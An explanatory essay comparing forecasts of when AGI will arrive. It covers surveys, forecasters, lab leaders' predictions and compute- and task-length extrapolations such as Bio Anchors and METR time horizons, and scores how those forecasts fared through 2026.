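At the end of October 2022, the median Metaculus forecast was 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for full AGI. By 24 March 2023, ten days after the release of GPT-4, the median forecast was a little over two years away for weak AGI and about ten years away for full AGI (Chris_Leong, 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*). In five months, the median had moved three years earlier for weak AGI and about seven years earlier for full AGI.

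A reader of that post fitted a line to the history of the full-AGI forecast and found that the predicted date was moving 5.5 years closer each year. On that trend, the predicted date would match the current date in October 2025. Using only data from 2022 onwards, the reader got a rate of 16 years per year and a match on 31 October 2023. Another reader objected that the forecast had dropped steeply in early 2022 and had been roughly flat since. This was closer to the truth, as the median in December 2024 was 2031, only about two years earlier than in March 2023.

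In a third Metaculus question, the community forecast that superintelligence would arrive 42.6 months after weak AGI. Adding this to the forecast date for weak AGI puts superintelligence at around the beginning of 2029, about four years before Metaculus forecasters expected full AGI. One reader attributed the discrepancy to the questions' different criteria, but the reader who had noticed it replied that superintelligence is still the harder milestone under those criteria. Different people answer different Metaculus questions, and medians do not add up exactly, but neither fact easily explains a discrepancy this large. The 42.6-month figure therefore deserves little weight, although it is the closest thing Metaculus has to a takeoff forecast.

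### Forecasters with a track record

Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or so. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants spent four months making forecasts, joining teams, writing out their reasons and revising. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2060 for decades, they also used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer.

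The milestone was a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* quickly. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. Nine AI experts gave 2046. Hadshar ranks the milestone as harder than Metaculus's weak AGI and easier than its full AGI. On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus's forecast for full AGI was twenty years earlier than the superforecasters' median for this milestone.

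Participants' written reasons for early dates included recent progress and the possibility that scaling would continue to work. Their reasons for late dates included a shortage of training data, the difficulty of generalising, diminishing returns and the poor record of earlier AGI forecasts. Some also thought that Metaculus was biased towards early dates for AI.

A follow-up survey showed that the forecasts were unstable. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy just as deeply. The superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, and about 26% of them gave it at least a 50% chance. Yet about 38% agreed with the plain statement that AGI would arise within fifty years.

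Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record, met on 21 January 2023, after the release of ChatGPT but before that of GPT-4. Its eight participants predicted when an AI could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who knows more than 95% of the population and can consult experts. On average they gave a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050, with a 50% date of 2041. Individual forecasts for 2030 were all between 20% and 40%, and individual 50% dates ranged from 2034 to 2060.

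Samotsvety's previous estimate had been 32% by late 2042. The members said the estimate changed partly because they had spent time using the newest models, and partly because they relied less on general formulas for how long problems stay unsolved and more on imagining AI progress year by year, taking into account a possible war over Taiwan.

| Forecasters | Date | Milestone | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
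| 1,714 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| 774 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus | March 2023 | Weak AGI | 2025 |
| Metaculus | March 2023 | Full AGI | about 2033 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Hard Turing test | 2041 |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Four tests, no robotics | 2060 |
| Tournament AI experts | October 2022 | Four tests, no robotics | 2046 |

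Metaculus, Samotsvety and the tournament did not all use the same definition, although 80,000 Hours lists them as if they did. Only Metaculus's full version includes the model car. The forecasts therefore disagree more than the list suggests, because the superforecasters gave the later date for the easier milestone.

### Amodei, Legg and Hinton

The most quoted individual forecasts of 2023 came from people inside the leading laboratories. In August, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that human-level AI "could happen in two or three years." His threshold was a model that, even after an hour or so of conversation, seems "basically like a generally well educated human", though people often repeat the remark as a forecast of AGI.

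Amodei said that this might not be the point at which models can take over most AI research, change how the economy works or threaten humanity's existence. To speed up research, a model must be able to help the thousand best experts, so being better than the average person is not enough. Companies also take time to fit a new tool into their work. Amodei suspected that the other thresholds would follow within a few years too, but called their order "murky".

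Amodei's reasons were mostly economic. He expected spending on the largest models to rise about a hundredfold while chips and algorithms also improved, and he thought only a deliberate slowdown for safety was likely to prevent the result. He thought the basic logic of an intelligence explosion was likely right but distrusted every detailed model of it. When he returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, considered his forecast about an hour's conversation basically accurate.

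Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can. He would test a machine on a very broad set of tasks, then let people search for something that humans can do and the machine can't. If they searched hard and found nothing, he would consider it AGI for practical purposes.

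Legg had held this view since about 2001, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Legg reasoned that if computing power and data both kept growing exponentially, researchers would have a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use them. During the 2020s, models could be trained on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and Legg guessed that this would eventually lead to AGI. In 2011 Legg published the forecast as a skewed probability distribution that peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. By 2023 models were training on more than a human lifetime's worth of data. Legg thought they still lacked some abilities, especially memory for recent events and the ability to search through possible solutions, but saw no large obstacle to adding them.

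Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, abruptly shortened his forecast for AI smarter than people. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he had once thought it was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He had long assumed that artificial neural networks were a poor imitation of the brain, but now suspected that they worked better in some respects.

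In April 2025 Hinton gave a range of 4 to 19 years, or 2029 to 2044. That is a year later than his 2023 range of 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, so PPC Land was wrong to call it a significant acceleration. Hinton did add that there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years.

### A disagreement about decades

In June 2023 the podcast host Soroush Pour and a guest on *The AGI Show* gave dates for both AGI and superintelligence, which few forecasters did. The guest later published the reasoning in *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*. They defined AGI as a system that can do most or all of the economically and politically useful tasks a human can do, and superintelligence as a system that is significantly better than humans at those tasks.

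| | AGI (50%) | Superintelligence (50%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | 2029 | 2032 | 3 years |
| Pour | 2068 | 2088 | 20 years |

The guest's main reason was that AI kept reaching human-level scores on new tests soon after people wrote them. Progress also came from many sources at once, including chips, data, training methods and network design, so the failure of one would not stop the rest. AI was already helping with the programming, which was a sign that progress would speed up. The guest was less certain than readers might infer from the dates, and gave 2060 as the year by which AGI was 90% likely.

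In mid-2024 the guest listed 17 tasks and estimated the chance that a general AI system would manage each by 2026, 2029 and 2034. For 2026, the guest gave five tasks a chance above 80% and five a chance below 20%, and expected about one in five such confident predictions to be wrong.

Three of the five expected successes clearly happened. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think achieved a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles in December 2024, a year before the guest expected a model to reach 85%. People who cannot program now build ordinary websites by describing what they want.

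The guest gave a chance below 20% that AI would generally succeed at computer tasks that take more than an hour and require planning and adapting. That now looks wrong, because by April 2026 the best models had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. This isn't quite certain, since the guest specified that the AI would work through a screen, keyboard and mouse in changing circumstances, and most of the measured tasks are tidier than that. Most of the other six predictions depend on a judgement, such as whether a generated film is coherent. In the one prediction that was probably wrong, the guest underestimated progress, despite being among the more aggressive forecasters of 2023.

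### Reasons to distrust the forecasters

Company leaders benefit when investors and recruits believe that AGI is near. 80,000 Hours accepts this but gives the leaders' forecasts some weight, because leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else. Self-interest can't explain every short timeline. Legg had arrived at his 2028 estimate for AGI about nine years before he co-founded DeepMind, and Hinton shortened his estimate around the time he left Google so that he could warn about the technology.

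AI researchers in general have less commercial interest in the answer, but writing papers about algorithms doesn't train them to predict the progress of a whole field. In 2022 the surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in about 2027. In 2023, when models could arguably already do this, they changed their estimate to 2025. Superforecasters know how to forecast, but most don't know how AI works. Their tournament predictions about the growth of training runs soon proved false.

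Many of these people listen to one another, which is the hardest problem to correct for. Legg has known Amodei since about 2005, and they have talked on and off about AGI safety. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read the same long report on AI risk, and the team acknowledged that people who find AI important may have been more likely to take part. Pour's guest cited Legg, Amodei, Altman, Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey as a sanity check. Treating all of these as independent evidence for short timelines therefore counts some of the evidence several times.

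Forecasters can also influence each other to agree on a late date. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. Discussion and reciprocal scoring both encourage people to converge, but the superforecasters' convergence on 2060 did not make that date more accurate.

### How the forecasts fared

Most of the dates forecast for AGI have not arrived, so nobody can score those forecasts yet. Scoring predictions about test scores, revenue and particular abilities is a partial substitute.

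In an early forecasting effort in 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI benchmark scores as of June 2024. They expected 32% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 68% on MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects. The actual scores were 88% and 90%. The forecasters were too optimistic about two tests on images and video, expecting 81% and 83% when models reached 74% and 78%. A reader of *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* objected that the forecasters had probably not foreseen how much companies would spend, so progress per dollar may have been slower than they expected. This is a fair point about efficiency, but the arrival date of AGI depends on total progress.

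In October 2026 Todd scored predictions covering the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
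| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

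Todd predicted faster progress than most did, but the two predictions that fell outside Todd's stated range were both much too slow. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the quicker progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Overall, events moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress.

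The AI Impacts respondents made their largest error in mathematics. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. Another survey of over a thousand researchers, in December 2024, gave a later date of about 2054. Less than two years after that, OpenAI published its computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). The 2023 respondents were wrong by about 24 years on a question in their own area of expertise, which is the strongest reason to discount their 2047 forecast.

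AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions, gives a different impression. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions, and four had failed. Hinton had expected radiologists to be obsolete by 2021. Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The ledger's editors choose the most prominent claims, which are usually the boldest, so the failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary forecasts. But three of the four failures concern AI's effect on work or its general superiority over people, where even fast technical progress has taken longer to have visible effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

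Forecasters underestimated the abilities that tests measure, which is a good reason to move their AGI dates earlier. But one can't infer from Todd's scores how much earlier, because AGI also requires abilities that few tests cover.

### The dates people give now

Experts still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis. The institute defines AGI as a system that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person costs. That is a demanding definition, and the panel answered before the mathematical results of the following months. Lee contrasts the survey with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor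 Nathan Benaich, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 but did not define AGI. That will make it hard to say next year whether Benaich was right.

AI progress has already outpaced part of Hinton's most recent forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Hinton expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and to match Einstein in perhaps twenty years. Three months later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

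Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his AGI forecast twice in 2026. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻 [The Paper], 2026) traces the change. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, in June he estimated three to five years, and by October he estimated two to three, which means late 2028 to late 2029. For Hassabis, AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) describes the "Einstein test" he has proposed for them, in which a system that knows only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to discover general relativity. This test requires originality more directly than any of the milestones in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

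Legg has kept to 2028, but now uses "minimal AGI" for what was simply AGI in Legg's 2023 forecast: an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In an interview with Hannah Fry, Legg gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Full AGI" would also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, with superintelligence further along the same scale. So even a forecaster with one of the shortest timelines expects several years between an AI that matches ordinary people and one that matches the best of them.

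## Dates extrapolated from computing power and task length

Most of the forecasters in those surveys gave a date without publishing a calculation. Another approach is to choose a quantity that grows steadily, estimate the value it must reach for AGI, and work out when it will get there. If the quantity grows by the same factor every year, then

years to AGI = log(value needed ÷ value today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

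Forecasters have mostly based their dates on the computing power used to train the largest models and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. They can measure the growth of both fairly easily, but the level needed for AGI is harder to determine.

### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2020. Her report, Bio Anchors, forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the term as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which probably means AI about as smart as a person.

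Cotra measured training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 of them. To guess how many transformative AI would take, she looked to biology. Her central guesses start from the amount of computation a human brain does, and they multiply three numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of thinking × number of training examples × seconds of experience per example.

The last number depends on how long a model must act before it finds out whether it did well. Someone balancing a broom finds out in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months. Lengthening the examples from one second to between three hours and twelve days raises the requirement by a factor of between ten thousand and a million. Cotra tried several lengths, added a far larger guess based on the total computation of all animal brains throughout evolution, and took a weighted average.

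She then estimated how fast companies would raise their spending, how fast chips would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. Together these give the growth of effective compute. Her median estimate for when someone could afford the training run was the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own forecast to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's forecast with later data. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%.

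Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image recognition. It found that by 2019 the best program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 program, to do equally well, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise something nobody has built yet. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the easy gains.

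This error alone moves the date by about 15 years. Growth of 3.6-fold a year from 2020 to 2053 multiplies effective compute by about 10^18. At 10.7-fold a year, the same increase takes until about 2038. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also lets AI speed up its own development, gave 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into that version, it gave 2030.

Critics disagree about how much credit Cotra deserves. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that such an elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses, for example about algorithms. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the biological comparisons altogether. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that estimating the computing requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It is too early to say whether the estimate was wrong, because nobody can check it until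 AGI exists, but correcting the growth rates alone produces a date that many people now find plausible.

### A worked example

Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, quoted more recent growth rates in 2023, in Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. The computing power that a dollar buys was doubling in about two years and training budgets in about six months. Algorithmic efficiency was doubling in less than a year. Rounding the last figure up to one year gives

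0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5 doublings a year,

or about 1.05 orders of magnitude, since a doubling is 0.30 of an order of magnitude. That is growth of about 11-fold a year, very close to the rate that the retrospective reports.

Suppose that the largest training run so far took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and that AGI needs 10^30. Compute must then grow by 5.5 orders of magnitude, which takes about 5 years. If AGI needs 10^36 instead, compute must grow by 11.5 orders of magnitude, which takes about 11 years. The second requirement is a million times larger but delays AGI by less than six years. Twelve days is also about a million times as long as one second, and no experiment in 2023 could show whether AGI required learning from one-second examples or twelve-day ones.

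The calculation assumes that budgets keep quadrupling every year, which they can't do for long. Patel had seen an estimate that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train. From there, the budget reaches about $70 billion after 5 years and about $190 trillion after 11, which is more than the world produces in a year. If budgets stop growing at $70 billion, only chips and algorithms continue to improve, at 1.5 doublings a year.

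| FLOP needed for AGI | Years, if budgets keep quadrupling | Years, if budgets stop at $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 5 | 5 |
| 10^36 | 11 | 18.5 |

AGI therefore comes either while spending is growing fast or considerably later. A small change in someone's estimate of the computing power AGI requires can move their date by many years if it pushes AGI past the end of that growth.

### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil

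In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, invited three forecasters to a three-hour written debate. *AI Timelines* records their median forecasts for how long it would take until AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave 4 years, Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI progress, gave 40.

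Kokotajlo used Cotra's method but thought AGI needed a few orders of magnitude less computation. He expected developers to train a model mostly on short examples and add a small number of long ones. In his illustration, a model learns from 100 trillion short examples and 100 million that last a million seconds each. If the short ones last a second, each group totals 10^14 seconds, so adding the long ones only doubles the computation. Making all 100 trillion examples that long would take a million times as much computation as using only the short ones.

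By the time of the debate, Cotra largely agreed with this. The remaining gap came from smaller doubts. Models were poor at learning new skills on the job and sometimes behaved erratically on strange inputs. Companies had also taken longer than she expected to turn language models into useful products. Kokotajlo accepted the last point but thought AI companies could use new systems internally long before customers could, and that AI would do much of the tedious work of fixing its own defects.

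Cotra gave about a 25% chance of reaching the milestone within three or four years, while spending could still rise quickly, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. After those years, companies would have to build more chip factories and data centres, and progress would slow. Kokotajlo's median falls in the fast period and Cotra's in the slow one, so a fairly modest disagreement puts their medians nine years apart. Cotra remarked that the difference between 25% and 50% is a single bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about.

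They also disagreed about how to allow for projects taking longer than planned. Erdil would multiply the estimated time by some factor. Kokotajlo replied that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend, since nobody halves the slope of a chip performance graph to allow for bad planning. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, so he had doubled the time to get 2027. This reply defends Cotra's date better than his own because, as he said, the early scenarios are the ones that rest on imagined steps.

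Erdil's date was much later because of doubts about the whole method. Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's captured most of what mattered. In that case, Erdil would have roughly agreed with Cotra. Otherwise, Erdil saw no other clear path to AGI and assumed the long delays typical of technologies that nobody has a plan for. Erdil therefore gave a one-in-three chance of waiting more than 75 years.

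The most concrete disagreement was about transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to something very different. People evolved to hunt on the savannah, and the same brains now run companies. GPT-4 reportedly couldn't play noughts and crosses. Erdil expected such gaps to stop AI from replacing researchers for a long time. Cotra also doubted that transfer would improve much within a few years, but thought AI trained directly on research tasks could speed up research without it. Erdil agreed to move substantially towards Cotra's view if an AI trained on some kinds of video game learned an entirely new kind in about an hour.

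Erdil's forecast has held up worst. In his median scenario, AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year within ten. The gold medal took less than two years, and the largest company passed that revenue in under three. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which AI did nearly all of one company's AI research by early 2026 and superintelligence arrived in the third quarter of that year. Neither happened, though he gave AGI by 2027 only a 50% chance. Cotra has since shortened her timeline, mainly because AI progressed almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks that take people a few hours.

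### Multiplying the steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest in 2023, argued for a far lower probability than any of the three. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of a human. They listed ten things that all had to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

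| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the project | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a long delay | 90% |
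| War does not derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the ten numbers gives 0.4%. The method is harsh even on optimists: someone who gives every step 80% ends up with only 11%.

Critics usually reply that arguments of this form commit what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many stages tend to give each a moderate probability, without fully imagining a world in which the earlier stages have succeeded. They also overlook ways of skipping a stage. Donald Trump won the Republican nomination after the forecaster Nate Silver had put his chance at about 2% in 2015, by listing six stages and giving each roughly even odds.

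The third step looks vulnerable to this reply, because engineers who already had AGI that learns faster than people could use it to reduce its own running costs. Raising the probability of this step from 16% to 80% raises the overall probability to 2%. The definition also accounts for part of the low estimate, because AI can do all cognitive work without robots and without enough chips to replace most of the workforce. Removing those two steps as well gives 7%. Still, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that a trend line leaves out wars, regulation and depressions. If one accepts their numbers, their last five steps alone reduce any forecast by more than 60%.

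### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The number of FLOPs used to train a model doesn't directly measure what the model can do. In March 2025 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure of ability called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

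METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures it:

1. METR collects over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks METR has to rely on experts' estimates.
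3. A model attempts each task several times, with tools for running code.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The curve, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it, is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. One can write it as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

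A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and AI usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

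| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | a few minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours, on harder tasks |

METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt was still slightly disappointed, having thought models might reach a horizon of eight hours by August 2025.

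By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour time horizon estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered that much too low.

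METR then built a new set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27 hours are close to Cotra's January prediction, but because the tasks changed, it is hard to say whether that prediction was right. For the same reason, comparing the last two rows of the table does not give a reliable growth rate.

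### Extending the task-length trend

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and a year is about 2,000. A task length of 27 hours has to double 2.6 times to reach a work-month and 6.2 times to reach a work-year.

| Task length | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | October 2028 | July 2030 |

Employers usually want more than a 50% success rate. In April 2026, the best models could complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. If that task length also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a work-month in January 2028 and a work-year in early 2029.

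The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect slower growth. Around 2024 companies began to put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. They could increase it quickly because it had been a small part of their spending. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as total spending, so the post predicted a return to the seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027. Kinniment and colleagues' figure suggests that this had not happened by November 2026. The limit on spending remains, since scaling at the present rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

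A harder problem is that nobody knows how long a task an AI must manage to count as AGI. Forecasters who use time horizons have to guess, just as those who use Bio Anchors have to guess how much computation AGI needs. Many projects last years, but a team can divide most of them into shorter pieces, so a horizon of a few weeks might be enough. But if the tasks used to measure horizons leave out something important, an AI might fall short of AGI however long its horizon is.

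### Whether the tasks resemble work

METR lists several reasons not to read an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work. Its human testers have never seen the project, so they are slower than an employee who knows it well. Real jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score, and models do worse on messy tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

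The November study included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One clear reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the gap still matters because automated AI research would require choosing research directions.

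Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most serious criticism. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at the companies' own research work. Naam compared these data with the horizons expected from the models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the expected horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam calculates that the trend implies a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

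If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay every extrapolated date by only about a year and a half, because 33 is about five doublings and each takes 3.6 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts, and if that continues, the delay will keep growing.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. This could matter a lot at 80% reliability, because even a perfect worker would succeed only 75% of the time if a quarter of the tasks had no solution. Another objection is that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be far ahead of both companies. Four months is also a short period for estimating a growth rate. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that METR's horizons substantially overstate how much ordinary research work a model can take over.

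### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has relied heavily on time horizons and has published its changes of mind in unusual detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells the story of an AI company that automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.

The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, though many readers took it for the group's median. The most likely year can be earlier than the median when there is a long tail of later possibilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. The others had medians from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, and the blog suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

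The group later focused on a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is well short of AGI. The table shows the median dates of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
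| April 2026 (Q1) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 (Q2.5) | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December dates were later than those behind *AI 2027*, mainly because the group had built a new model in which AI speeds up research less before it can do all of the coding.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the return to earlier dates. New models had kept up the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him and not because a measurement required it. At his new doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

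In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to avoid guessing the required horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His final date was earlier because the full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development.

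Extrapolations from time horizons and from company revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave January 2029.

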